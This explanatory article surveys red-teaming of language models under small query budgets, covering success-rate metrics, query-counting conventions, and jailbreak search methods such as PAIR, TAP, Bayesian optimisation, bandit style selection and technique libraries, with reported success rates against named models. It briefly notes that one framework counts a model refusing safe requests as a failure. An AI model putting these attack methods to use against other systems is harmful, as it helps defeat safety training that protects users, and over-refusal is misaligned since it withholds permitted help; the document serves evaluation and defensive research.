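# Red-teaming AI models with very few queries: what it can find, what it misses and how to report it

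## What red-teaming under a query budget means

Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to learn where it fails. With AI, it mostly means sending inputs to a language model, or to a product built on one, and watching for behaviour the developer has ruled out, such as giving instructions for a crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists red-teaming among the common methods of assessing risk from general-purpose AI. According to the report, red-teaming's advantage over a fixed benchmark is that testers can adapt their inputs to the system they are testing.

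Red-teaming under a query budget means setting a limit in advance on the number of inputs. Each input takes money, time, someone's attention or part of an allowance set by the model's provider. The smallest budgets, from one input to a few dozen for each behaviour tested, can produce a result in time to inform an imminent decision.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a customer-service chatbot will help a stranger set up a phishing website. That undesired behaviour is the *goal*, and the chatbot is the *target*. A *query* is one call to the target that returns one response. A *judge*, which may be a person, a written rule or a second model, then gives a verdict of 1 if the response helps with phishing and 0 if not.

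The verdict on whether an attack succeeded can be wrong. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks (cases where an input gets a model past its safety training). Llama Guard, the model they went on to use as their judge, wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless cases and missed 47% of the jailbreaks.

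An *attempt* is one complete try at a goal, and the tester may make another if the chatbot refuses. An attempt takes one query in the phishing example, but several when it is a whole conversation or a task for an agent (a model that acts through software tools). The *query budget* is the largest number of queries the tester may send, and testers should state it both per goal and in total. A *few-query protocol* is a test procedure with a budget of one to a few dozen queries per goal. In an *adaptive protocol*, the tester chooses the next query based on earlier responses, so a protocol that sends the same twenty messages to every target is not adaptive.

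Testers usually work through a list of goals and condense the verdicts into the attack success rate at *k* attempts, or *ASR@k*: the share of goals achieved at least once in *k* attempts. With *n* goals, and s_ij for the verdict on attempt *j* at goal *i*,

$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le j\le k}s_{ij}.$$

Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of ten goals. Two goals fall at the first attempt and three more at a later one, and 7 of the 50 attempts succeed. ASR@1 is then 20%, ASR@5 is 50%, and the share of successful attempts is 14%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the name "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests the last of these figures, a share of attacks, when the rate counts goals. ASR depends on the *per-goal success probability*, the chance that a single attempt at a given goal succeeds.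 This probability differs from goal to goal, so a tester cannot tell from ASR@1 alone how fast ASR@k will climb.

### What "20 queries" can mean

The twenty queries in the title of Chao and colleagues' paper are a typical count for goals on which the attack succeeded. The attack could make up to 90 queries to the target per goal, in 30 parallel streams of up to three queries each. Against GPT-4 it succeeded on 48 of 100 goals, using 23.7 queries per success on average. The 52 failures each used all 90 queries, and including them raises the average to about 58 queries per goal. Each query to the target also required one call to the attacking model, which wrote the input, and one to the judge.

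He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose stricter counting rules. Every response that the target generates counts as one target call, even if several come back from a single batched request, and a goal that never succeeds is averaged in at the full budget. Calls to the attacking model are counted separately because the two can trade off. The automated method that used the fewest target calls in their comparison averaged only 3.9 per goal, but it needed many rounds of rewriting by the attacking model before anything reached the target. He and colleagues also reject combining everything into one count of computing operations, because outsiders cannot see how much computation a closed model uses and because equal computation can involve very different amounts of exposure for the target.

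A query budget can also count whole conversations. *TRACE* (2026) gives the budgets of two multi-turn attack methods, both of which make three attempts per goal. Each attempt is a conversation of up to seven turns in one method and up to ten in the other, so three attempts can mean as many as 21 or 30 exchanges with the target. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) counts each call as one query, even when the input contains several turns of dialogue. Both conventions are reasonable, but a reader cannot tell from the number alone which one was used.

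The published record of a test may also leave out many of the calls it made. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tests a branching multi-turn attack on large models. Its stored conversations include only the successful paths and contain between 200 and 1,968 messages for each of the seven models listed. The full test made more than 97,000 calls to the targets, attacker and evaluator combined, including calls on abandoned branches. The number of calls depended heavily on how vulnerable the model was, from fewer than 1,400 per 100 goals for highly vulnerable models to over 24,000 for resistant ones.

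Here is what a bare "20 queries" could mean for a list of 159 goals:

| Reading of "20 queries" | Calls to the target, whole list |
|---|---|
| 20 target calls per goal | up to 3,180 |
| 20 conversations per goal, at most 10 turns each | up to 31,800 |
| 20 calls per goal, shared by attacker, target and judge | up to 954 (six full cycles per goal) |
| 20 target calls in total | 20, with at least 139 goals untouched |

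The figure of 159 goals comes from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which took them from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The main experiment estimated success rates from 100 attempts at each goal. That makes 159 × 100 = 15,900 target calls for one attack method against one target, and 95,400 for the study's three methods and two targets. If a model writes a new input for each attempt and another model judges each response, 15,900 attempts require 47,700 model calls. The simplest of the three methods only alters letters at random, so it needs no attacking model and requires 31,800 calls.

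### Three kinds of "real time"

People who ask for real-time red-teaming may want results during a live session, before a release decision, or repeatedly while a system is in service. The query budget runs out for a different reason in each case.

Delay is the main constraint in a live session because somebody is waiting. An adaptive protocol cannot choose its next query until the target has answered and the judge has evaluated the response. At ten seconds per cycle, twenty sequential queries take more than three minutes, and longer if a person reads every response. Running queries in parallel streams shortens the wait but allows less adaptation. Chao and colleagues, whose streams were only three queries deep, reported that a successful jailbreak of Vicuna, a small open model, took 34 seconds on average and cost under three cents.

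Before a release, the deadline is a calendar date that may be months away. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of published exercises by Feffer and colleagues, mentions two that lasted six to seven months before the model came out. Money and expert hours then matter more than seconds. Some testers set a spending limit in the protocol. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues allowed themselves one dollar of API use for each of 574 harmful strings they tried to get a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce. Spending at most ten cents per string was enough to succeed on 79.6% of them, and the whole test cost $80. A few-query test is most suitable before a release when little time is left, for example after a late change to a model that has already been through a longer exercise.

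*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) argues that red-teaming has to be repeated, especially when the application's structure changes. A modest test of 3,180 calls, run daily, adds up to about 1.16 million calls a year. The provider's rules may limit testers outside the company before price does. He et al. point out that commercial services impose quotas and rate limits, and that a stream of hostile queries can trigger abuse detection and get the account suspended. Human attention is also scarce, because someone has to review the failures from each run.

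### History: from thousands of queries to tens

The figures in this part are mostly historical. Those from 2023 and 2024 are for models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how well current systems would resist attacks.

Attackers first learned to limit their queries when attacking image classifiers. Someone without access to a classifier's internals could craft a misleading image on a different model and try it on the target, but this rarely made the target give one specific wrong label. Hayase and colleagues report that attacks that queried the target directly could reach nearly 100% success at this with a few thousand queries.

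Early work on language models also used many queries. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) called 20,000 queries to a dialogue model a "limited query budget". This covered the whole search, which looked for as many varied failures as possible and had no list of separate goals. GCG, a well-known attack from the same year that needs access to the model's internals, used around 256,000 queries per goal (500 iterations with 512 candidates each) in the version that Chao and colleagues ran for comparison.

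Chao and colleagues' cap of 90 queries was a large reduction, but their method succeeded on only 4% of goals against Llama-2 and none against Claude-2. The small budget probably doesn't fully explain these results, since GCG succeeded on only 2% of goals against Llama-2 with its quarter of a million queries. By 2026, He and colleagues were testing GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a limit of 20 target calls per goal. Their method succeeded on 85% of goals against GPT-5 within that limit.

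### Finding a failure or measuring a rate

Two testers can send identical queries, one to get a transcript proving that the target can fail in a certain way and the other to learn how often it fails. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first use an "existence proof" and largely exempt it from their criticism of success rates, because it isn't meant to measure anything.

A tester looking for an example of a failure may use whatever works, such as giving up on a goal that looks hopeless, putting the remaining queries into a promising one, or picking inputs that seem likely to cause trouble. Lee and colleagues automated the choice of inputs. Their procedure uses past verdicts to predict which inputs will probably draw an offensive reply, and tries those next. It finds more failures that way, but because it favors inputs likely to fail, the number of failures per 20,000 queries doesn't measure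 how often an ordinary user would meet one.

Measuring a rate also requires an *estimand*, the exact quantity the tester means to estimate. In Chouldechova and colleagues' framework, this depends on where the goals come from, what counts as success, what access and resources the attacker has, and how verdicts on single attempts combine into a verdict on the goal. They examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher figure came from the best of 392 responses per goal and the lower one from a single response, so the gap does not show that the first method is better, even though both figures may be correct. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

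A tester with a small budget can stop working on a goal after the first success without affecting ASR@k, because further attempts could not change that goal's result. But if the tester moves unused attempts from harder goals to easier ones, the figure is no longer ASR@k, because the harder goals have had fewer than *k* attempts. A test that began as a search for examples therefore usually cannot produce a rate afterwards.

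### How rounds and teams change the result

Bengio and colleagues report that the outcome of a red-team exercise, including the range of risks it covers, can depend significantly on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds, and the model's access to tools. They don't quantify these effects. The work they cite on rounds concerns multi-turn jailbreaks by humans, so "rounds" probably means turns of a conversation rather than fresh attempts.

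*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, explains that extra turns and retries let an attacker recover from a refusal or abandon a conversation that is going nowhere, so a higher success rate may reflect more searching rather than a better method. *SIRAJ* (2025) trained an automated red-teamer for agents with three rounds. Its success rate against GPT-5 kept rising when it ran for more rounds, so a protocol that stopped after three would have reported a lower rate.

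Red teams differ at least as much as their query budgets do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past manual exercises by number of red-teamers (fewer than 100, 100 to 999, or 1,000 or more) and by whether they worked alone or together. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, a team's members and resources affected which risks it prioritized and how deeply it explored them. A chemist and a crowd worker with the same budget of twenty queries would test a model very differently.

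Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low, because red teams often miss flaws, particularly when their access or resources are limited, as they are by design in a few-query test. Two terms help describe what such a test may have missed. *Coverage* is the share of a defined space of attacks or failures that the test has examined, so it can't be calculated until the space is defined. *Missing mass* is the probability that the next failure found will be of a type not yet seen. It is probably large if the last ten failures were all of new types. If the same two types keep recurring, it may be small, or the search may be covering only a small part of the space.

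## How few-query protocols choose their queries

The simplest way for a tester with twenty queries to choose what to send, and in what order, is to follow a fixed list. The tester can also revise each input based on the last response, use a statistical model to pick from a pool of test cases (Bayesian optimisation), learn which style of attack works (a bandit algorithm), or start from what earlier tests found. Many protocols combine several of these methods. A procedure that learns from verdicts has to choose its first queries more or less blindly, so at the smallest budgets it may do little better than a good fixed list.

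### A fixed list

With a fixed list, no response affects what the tester sends next. The tester can therefore send all the queries at once, and two models that receive the same list are easy to compare. The drawback is that some queries use techniques that the target resists.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *JailbreakSkill* how much the choice of technique can matter. They collected 16 techniques for rewriting a harmful request and tried each once on every goal, against eight models. The goals came from HarmBench (400) and AdvBench, an older list of 520 harmful instructions. The technique with the best average succeeded 42.1% of the time, but it never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AdvBench. Choosing the best single technique with hindsight covered 54.0% of goals, while all 16 together covered 72.6%.

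A list of varied techniques is therefore better than one favourite, but the order matters when there are fewer queries than techniques. If a tester has ten queries, tries 16 techniques in random order and only one works on a given goal, the chance of reaching it is 10/16, or 62.5%. If two techniques work, the chance of reaching at least one rises to 87.5%. Wen and colleagues calculated that random ordering with ten queries would succeed on 63.9% of AdvBench goals and 60.7% of HarmBench goals. Ordering the same 16 techniques by their past results raised these figures to 72.0% and 68.1%.

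### Propose, judge and revise

In a revision loop, an attacking model reads the target's last response and the judge's score, then revises its input to the target. Chao and colleagues' PAIR method works this way. A related method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), writes several variations at each step and drops the unpromising ones. Wen and colleagues ran TAP for up to ten rounds, with three variations per candidate and at most three candidates kept after each round.

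The loop uses the text of the response as well as the verdict. When a refusal includes a reason, the attacking model can use it to decide what to change, so even a failed query can help (the next section covers how much). But PAIR and TAP work on one goal at a time, and what the attacking model learned on one goal doesn't help with the next. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds that trial-and-error attackers tend to find a semantically narrow range of successes. A loop is a reasonable choice for a tester with one important goal, but a weaker one for finding the different ways a model fails.

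### Bayesian optimisation over a pool of test cases

Bayesian optimisation suits a tester who has far more candidate inputs than queries. Lee and colleagues applied it to red-teaming in 2023. The models they tested are old, but the procedure still shows how a tester can use every verdict to choose later queries.

The search starts from a pool of possible inputs, which Lee and colleagues took from dialogue datasets or generated with a language model. Their largest pool held one million inputs. A classifier gives the target's response to an input *u* a score *f*(*u*) from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counts as a failure. The tester can learn *f*(*u*) only by querying the target with *u*.

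A *surrogate model* predicts the scores of inputs that the tester has not sent. Lee and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which works from the similarity between inputs, each represented as a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. For an untested input, it gives a predicted score μ(*u*) and a standard deviation σ(*u*), which grows as the input gets further from anything already tested. Because the surrogate learns from scores rather than pass or fail, it can also learn from near misses.

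A search that looked only for high scores could find one failure and then send a long series of near copies. Lee and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for repetition:

$$L(u)=f(u)-\lambda\,B(u).$$

Here *B*(*u*) is the Self-BLEU score of the failures found so far together with *u*. Self-BLEU is higher when the texts in a set overlap more in wording. The weight λ changes during the run to keep the failures varied enough. The tester can calculate *B*(*u*) without a query, so *f*(*u*) is the only uncertain part of *L*(*u*). The predicted value of *L*(*u*) is μ(*u*) − λ*B*(*u*), and its standard deviation is still σ(*u*).

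The rule for picking the next case is *expected improvement*:

$$\text{EI}(u)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(L(u)-L^{+},\,0)\right],$$

where *L*⁺ is the best value reached so far. In working out *L*⁺, Lee and colleagues treat every score above 0 as 0. One extremely offensive response therefore does not raise the bar for a milder failure of a different kind.

The rule can choose an input with a lower predicted score if that prediction is more uncertain. In an example with no repetition penalty and *L*⁺ equal to 0, the surrogate predicts a score of −0.1 for input A, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and −0.3 for input B, with a standard deviation of 0.4. B has a 23% chance of scoring above 0, against 2% for A. The rule picks B because its expected improvement is about 0.05, against 0.0004 for A.

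The search begins with a random sample from the pool, fits the surrogate, sends a batch of the most promising inputs, and fits the surrogate again. A second version also replaces words in the inputs it selects, so it can find failures outside the pool.

Lee and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries to the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, 10,000 to GPT-3, and 5,000 to each of two chatbots based on GPT-3.5. On BlenderBot, 0.8% of queries chosen at random from the million-input pool produced a failure. Bayesian optimisation raised this to 10.3%, and the version that edits inputs reached 39.1%. The baseline with the highest failure rate on that pool, a language model fine-tuned on known failures, reached 12.0%, but it had the advantage of access to BlenderBot's responses to the whole pool beforehand. The failures it found were also more repetitive than the editing version's (Self-BLEU 58.9 against 48.6).

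A simpler method can achieve some of this gain. One baseline sent the inputs that looked most offensive in themselves. On a dataset of adversarial dialogue, 57.2% of its queries to BlenderBot produced failures, against 57.5% for Bayesian optimisation with access to the same information about the inputs. But this method isn't dependable. It did worse than random choice at making GPT-3 produce toxic text (24.0% against 34.1%), while Bayesian optimisation reached 59.1%.

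The method takes far fewer queries than testing a million inputs, but still too many for a few-query protocol. If 0.8% of inputs cause a failure, twenty random queries have only about a 15% chance of finding a failure, so the surrogate would have to learn almost entirely from safe responses.

### Learning which style works

A bandit algorithm simplifies the learning problem by keeping a running score for each of a few options instead of predicting the result for every possible input. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm has to divide its limited queries between *exploration*, which means trying options whose value is still uncertain, and *exploitation*, which means using the option that has worked best so far.

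Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, used ten attack styles as the options, including role play and slang. For each style they trained a small add-on to an open model, Mistral-7B, to write attacks in that style. During the test, a bandit algorithm chooses the style and a safety classifier judges the target's response. They tried two rules. The first, ε-greedy, uses the best style so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The other is called UCB, for upper confidence bound. In its standard form it picks the style with the highest value of

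$$\bar{x}_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where x̄ᵢ is the average reward of style *i*, nᵢ is the number of times it has been tried, *t* is the number of queries so far, and *c* is √2 in their experiments. The second term is a bonus for styles that have had few trials.

Their results suggest that exploration is a disadvantage when queries are very few. With one attempt per goal against GPT-4o, UCB succeeded on 29.8% of goals, while Atoxia, a trained attacker that does not adapt during the test, succeeded on 48.2%. With ten attempts, UCB succeeded on 93.3% and Atoxia on 82.4%. These rates are probably too high for both methods, because any response that contained none of a list of refusal phrases counted as a success. Ziakas and colleagues say that the bandit needs enough queries to identify the best style with high confidence, and that a strict limit may prevent this.

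Twenty queries split evenly across ten styles allow two trials per style. Suppose the best style works half the time and the other nine work 20% of the time. There is a 25% chance that the best style fails both its trials, and a 31% chance that at least one of the others succeeds in both. A tester who picks the style with the most successes, breaking ties at random, will choose the best one only about 31% of the time. With 200 queries, or twenty per style, that rises to close to 90%. The UCB bonus reflects the same uncertainty. After two trials of each style it is 1.73, while the reward ranges only from 0 to 1.

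Finding a failure is much easier than finding the best style. If the trials in this example are independent, the same twenty queries have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one failure. A bandit that hasn't learned much can therefore work well for a tester who only needs one failure, but reporting that the model is weak against a particular style takes far more queries.

In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas and colleagues suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose what a model is vulnerable to. But two selection rules favored different styles against the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. UCB used historical scenarios most often (34.7% of the time), while ε-greedy used uncommon dialects 71.3% of the time and historical scenarios only 5.7%. The ε-greedy rule probably settled early on a style that was good enough, so how often a rule uses a style is weak evidence that the style is the model's main weakness.

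A bandit can gather more evidence by carrying its scores from one goal to the next. Ziakas and colleagues' bandit must have done so in at least one experiment, because it raised the success rate with a single attempt per goal, and a bandit that restarted for each goal would have had no earlier results to learn from. How much a bandit can learn this way depends on the total number of attempts in the test, not the number per goal. For example, one attempt at each of 100 goals gives ten trials per style.

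Larger sets of options need more queries, even when the algorithm can generalise between options. Zymet and colleagues built instructions for an attacking model from a public collection of harmful requests and tactics. One request and two tactics can be combined in more than eight trillion ways. A small neural network predicted which combinations would succeed, so a verdict on one combination also changed the scores of similar ones. Over 10,000 trials against Llama-3.3-70B, 55.8% of attacks succeeded with the most exploitative setting, 24.7% with a more exploratory setting and 18.3% with random combinations. The network had at least 2,201 adjustable weights, so it would have learned very little from twenty verdicts.

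### Adaptive testing against replay of fixed cases

CART (Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming), which Microsoft researchers released in September 2026, combines several of these ideas. In each round, the system chooses a risk category and a testing strategy, and it may also retrieve a stored test case, or seed. An attacking model uses these to write a new test, the target responds and a judge scores the result. The attacking model also has to vary features such as the language, format or setting so that it doesn't keep sending the same test.

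To choose the category, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, use Thompson sampling, a bandit rule that explores by drawing random numbers. For a category with *n* tests and *f* failures, the system draws a number from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(f+1,\;n-f+1)$$

and tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose that each of twelve categories has had one test and only one of them produced a failure. That category then has a 43% chance of being next, compared with 8% if the choice were uniform. The other eleven still share the remaining 57%, so one lucky result doesn't take over the search.

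Zhang and colleagues compared this procedure with sending the seeds unchanged. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on three groups of seeds:

| Seeds | Number of cases | Adaptive budget per run |
|---|---|---|
| Threat frameworks and other selected risks | 76 | 1,000 rounds |
| Three benchmarks of harmful requests and tasks | 760 | 1,000 rounds |
| Tests of agents that use tools | 3,254 | 3,200 rounds |

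According to Zhang and colleagues, adaptive testing found a higher failure rate and a higher average risk score than replay for every model with an available baseline. For GLM-5.2 on the harm benchmarks, the failure rate was about 15 percentage points higher. The gap was widest on the agent tests, where replay found almost no failures.

The choice of attacking model had a large effect on the measured failure rate. In a separate experiment with Kimi K2.6 as the target, each of the seven models served as attacker with each of the seven as judge. Replay gave failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge, while the 49 adaptive runs gave rates between 8.1% and 77.0%. The average adaptive rate was 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the attacker and 57.8% with GPT-5.5. Each pairing was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

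Zhang and colleagues warn that their figures describe what the testing policy found and do not estimate how often the models fail in deployment. Like the Bayesian search, the policy is designed to focus on likely failures. In one run of 99 rounds, 58 of the 87 rounds after the initial survey went to two categories.

The comparison itself also calls for caution. CART counts several kinds of behaviour as failures, including refusing a safe request and making false claims about the model's identity. Adaptive runs that started from the harm benchmarks tested these behaviours widely, but the original benchmark prompts mostly didn't, so the two failure rates partly measure different things. Replay also lacks both the feedback and the attacking model that rewrites the seeds, so some of the gain could come from rewriting alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated each component's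 effect, and they give no confidence intervals. Zymet and colleagues' comparison with random combinations and Wen and colleagues' comparison with random ordering are better evidence that feedback itself helps.

CART also starts slowly. In the 99-round run, it surveyed each category once in the first twelve rounds and found its first failure in round 13. A tester with only twelve queries would have reported no failures, and one with twenty would have had only eight left to follow up on anything. Zhang and colleagues tracked seven of the runs against Kimi from 15 to 285 cases, and the failure rates changed substantially early on before stabilizing.

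### Reuse, and a comparison at equal budgets

A tester can avoid some of this slow start by reusing results from earlier tests. Wen and colleagues took most of their 16 techniques from published research and public code. Their system, released in August 2026, records how well each technique works in each risk category. It uses a version of UCB to choose the order of techniques and stops when one succeeds or after ten target calls.

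All goals in a run share this record, so goals near the end of the list benefit from hundreds of earlier results. In each category, the system ranks techniques it has not yet tried first, in library order, so the first 16 attempts in a new category normally follow a fixed list. In a short test with two or three goals per category, the system might have little chance to use earlier results.

Wen and colleagues compared their system with four others at a limit of ten target calls per goal. The four were PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo (which stores successful strategies for reuse) and ReNeLLM (which rewrites requests and places them inside other scenarios). The results are averages over eight models. The last column covers both lists of goals and counts calls to other models for writing, evaluating or filtering attacks, excluding the final judge.

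| Method | ASR@10, AdvBench | ASR@10, HarmBench | Average query count, AdvBench | Other calls per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 32.7% | 39.7% | 8.12 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 70.9% | 54.6% | 5.60 | 38.8 |
| ReNeLLM | 59.1% | 53.6% | 5.84 | 51.2 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 33.6% | 29.6% | 8.11 | 17.6 |
| JailbreakSkill, random order | 63.9% | 60.7% | 5.98 | not given |
| JailbreakSkill, UCB order | 72.0% | 68.1% | 4.14 | 3.1 |

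JailbreakSkill has the highest average success rate on both lists, but on AdvBench its lead over TAP is only 1.1 points. Results also differ widely between models, and JailbreakSkill doesn't lead on all of them. On AdvBench, TAP succeeded on 66.5% of goals against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and JailbreakSkill on 41.9%. Against GPT-5.4, PAIR reached 29.4% and JailbreakSkill 13.9%. All the methods that needed a model to write their attacks used the same small one, Qwen2.5-7B. This is fair in that no method had a stronger attacking model than another, but PAIR and TAP depend heavily on what that model can work out from a refusal, so they might do better with a stronger one.

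With a larger budget, JailbreakSkill also tries to learn new techniques. After ten calls, a model examines the unsolved goals and creates new rewriting procedures, and the system keeps any that solve at least one more goal. Each unsolved goal can receive up to 20 further attempts. Against GPT-5.4 on AdvBench, this raised the success rate from 13.9% to 62.5%. Some of that increase must come from the extra attempts, since PAIR also improved, from 29.4% to 45.2%, when its limit rose from ten calls to thirty. Across the five models in this part of the study, TAP slightly outperformed JailbreakSkill on AdvBench at thirty calls (75.1% against 74.2%), while JailbreakSkill outperformed the best baseline on HarmBench (67.9% against 63.5%).

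### What an average query count contains

The average query count in the table is not the number of queries that a successful attack needs, because Wen and colleagues charge each failure the full budget, as He and colleagues recommend. If *p* is the share of goals on which the attack succeeds, *m* is the average number of queries for a success, and *B* is the cap, then

$$\text{average query count}=p\,m+(1-p)\,B.$$

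On AdvBench, JailbreakSkill has *p* = 0.72, *B* = 10 and an average of 4.14 queries. Failures contribute 0.28 × 10 = 2.8 queries to that average. Successes contribute the other 1.34, so they averaged 1.34 / 0.72, or about 1.9 queries each. The same calculation gives 3.8 for TAP and 3.7 for JailbreakSkill with random ordering. Learning the order therefore roughly halved the number of queries per success, a larger proportional drop than the fall in the overall average from 5.98 to 4.14.

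Now suppose the tester raises the cap to thirty calls and the attack succeeds on no further goals. The average becomes 1.34 + 0.28 × 30, or about 9.7. The success rate is the same and successful attacks take as few calls as before, but the average query count has more than doubled. In practice, the attack would probably succeed on some goals between the tenth and thirtieth calls, which would lower the average a little.

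The query cap matters most when a model is hard to attack. Against GPT-5.4 on AdvBench, JailbreakSkill averaged 9.12 queries, of which 8.61 came from failures. With a cap of thirty and no new successes, the average would be about 26. These averages depend mostly on where the tester chose to stop. Leaving failures out would be worse, because a method that succeeded once, on its first query, and failed on 99 other goals would then average one query. Counting the full budget for each failure is sensible, but the average can only be interpreted alongside the cap and the success rate.

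### Who paid for the preparation

Many methods that need few queries during a test do part of their work beforehand, and the number of calls to the target during the test doesn't include that work. *Red-Bandit* uses ten attack writers trained with reinforcement learning before the test. JailbreakSkill draws on years of published attacks, which themselves took queries to develop. Even CART, which trains no models, starts from 4,090 stored cases.

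Ziakas and colleagues' results suggest how much preparation can help. With one attempt per goal against Llama-3.1-8B, an untrained attacker that chose styles at random succeeded 38.5% of the time. Adding the bandit raised this to 50.9%, and training the attack writers without the bandit raised it to 55.8%. Using both raised it to 58.7%, so once the writers had been trained, the bandit's learning during the test added only 2.9 points.

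Moving model calls from testing to preparation may be worthwhile for a company that tests its own models regularly. If preparation takes 10,000 calls and reduces each later test from 2,000 calls to 500, the company uses fewer calls overall from the seventh test onward. For a single test, the preparation would be wasteful unless someone else had already done it or the result had to arrive within minutes. A comparison of the total calls each method uses should therefore include preparation, divided by the number of tests that will use it.

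Outside attackers can prepare too, and much of that preparation may be invisible to the company whose model they intend to attack. Ziakas and colleagues trained their attack writers without querying the target, by rewarding inputs that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. Rate limits and abuse detection on the target would not have affected this stage. The number of queries during the attack is therefore the right figure for judging whether such defences would stop a prepared attacker. A test that starts without preparation could make the target look safer than it is.

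Preparation is less useful when the target model changes. Wen and colleagues took seven of their most successful new techniques and tried each once per goal on requests not used to develop them. The average success rate was 36.2% on the models for which the system had developed the techniques, 40.6% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 25.6% on GLM 5.2. One technique's success rate fell from 44.4% on GPT-5.4 to zero on GLM 5.2. A prepared test may find nothing on a new model simply because its techniques don't suit that model, so the tester should keep part of the budget for methods that can adapt.

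## How much one answer can tell the tester

The value of an answer depends on how uncertain the tester was before seeing it. *Mutual information* measures how much an answer reduces that uncertainty on average. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a chatbot has a keyword filter. An answer that always shows correctly whether the filter exists carries one bit. If the answer is right only 90% of the time, it carries 0.53 bits, and if it is right half the time, it carries none. With *T* for the hidden property and *Z* for the answer,

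$$I(Z;T)=H(T)-H(T\mid Z),$$

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty before the answer and *H*(*T*|*Z*) is the average uncertainty after it. For a yes-or-no property with probability *p* of a yes, the uncertainty is

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A tester who starts at even odds has *h*(0.5) = 1 bit of uncertainty. An answer that is 90% reliable leaves *h*(0.9) = 0.47 bits, so it removes 0.53 bits.

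A judge's verdict of success or failure carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if the tester thought both results equally likely. If 5% of attacks on a target succeed, a verdict carries no more than 0.29 bits on average, and the tester learns very little from the usual refusal. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of language models in a questioning game, proves that if each answer can take at most *A* values, *N* answers carry at most *N* log₂ *A* bits, even if the answers are noisy and each question depends on earlier answers. Twenty verdicts can therefore distinguish at most about a million (2²⁰) possibilities. An answer may also carry no information at all. The text of a response can carry much more information than the verdict on it, which is how a revision loop such as PAIR can learn from refusals.

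### A claimed minimum number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information to set a minimum on the number of queries that an attack needs. Let ε be the failure probability that the attacker will accept, and let I_max be the most information that a single query can reveal about the property the attacker is after. They claim that

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}.$$

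A tester who learns 0.1 bits per query would need at least 67 queries to bring the probability of failure down to 1%. The paper suggests that providers could use the formula to decide how much a service should reveal and how many queries it should allow.

The keyword filter is a counterexample to the formula. If the answer always shows correctly whether the filter exists, one query settles the question with no error, but the formula requires at least seven queries for a 1% error and 20 for an error of one in a million. The theorem covers this case because it allows any hidden property and any response that depends on the query, the property and random noise.

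The formula also fails when answers are unreliable. In the table below, the tester starts with even odds, repeats the same query and accepts the majority answer. Errors are independent from one answer to the next.

| How often each answer is right | Information per answer | Claimed minimum for 1% error | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit | 7 | 1 |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 13 | 5 |
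| 60% of the time | 0.029 bits | 229 | about 130 |

A provider that relied on the formula might allow ten queries in the second case and believe the property was safe, even though five would reveal it with 99% accuracy.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, which *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) describes as the oldest information-theoretic tool for showing that no algorithm can achieve a certain goal. For a yes-or-no property, it means that the uncertainty left after *N* answers can be no more than *h*(ε) if the error is to stay below ε (for ε under one half). The proof also assumes that *N* answers reveal at most *N* × I_max bits. Together these give

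$$N\,I_{\max}\ \ge\ H(T)-h(\varepsilon).$$

Kaneko and Baldwin then point out, correctly, that *h*(ε) is less than log₂(1/ε). Substituting this gives

$$N\,I_{\max}\ >\ H(T)-\log_2(1/\varepsilon),$$

but the next line of the proof is *N* × I_max ≥ log₂(1/ε), which does not follow. The initial uncertainty *H*(*T*) has disappeared and the other term has changed sign. With even odds and a 1% error, the valid inequality says only that the answers carry more than 1 − 6.64 = −5.64 bits, which is always true.

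The inequality before the substitution is more useful. For a 1% error, it gives a minimum of 0.92/I_max queries, which is 1, 2 and 32 for the three rows of the table. These minimums are correct, but with noisy answers they are well below what the tester needs.

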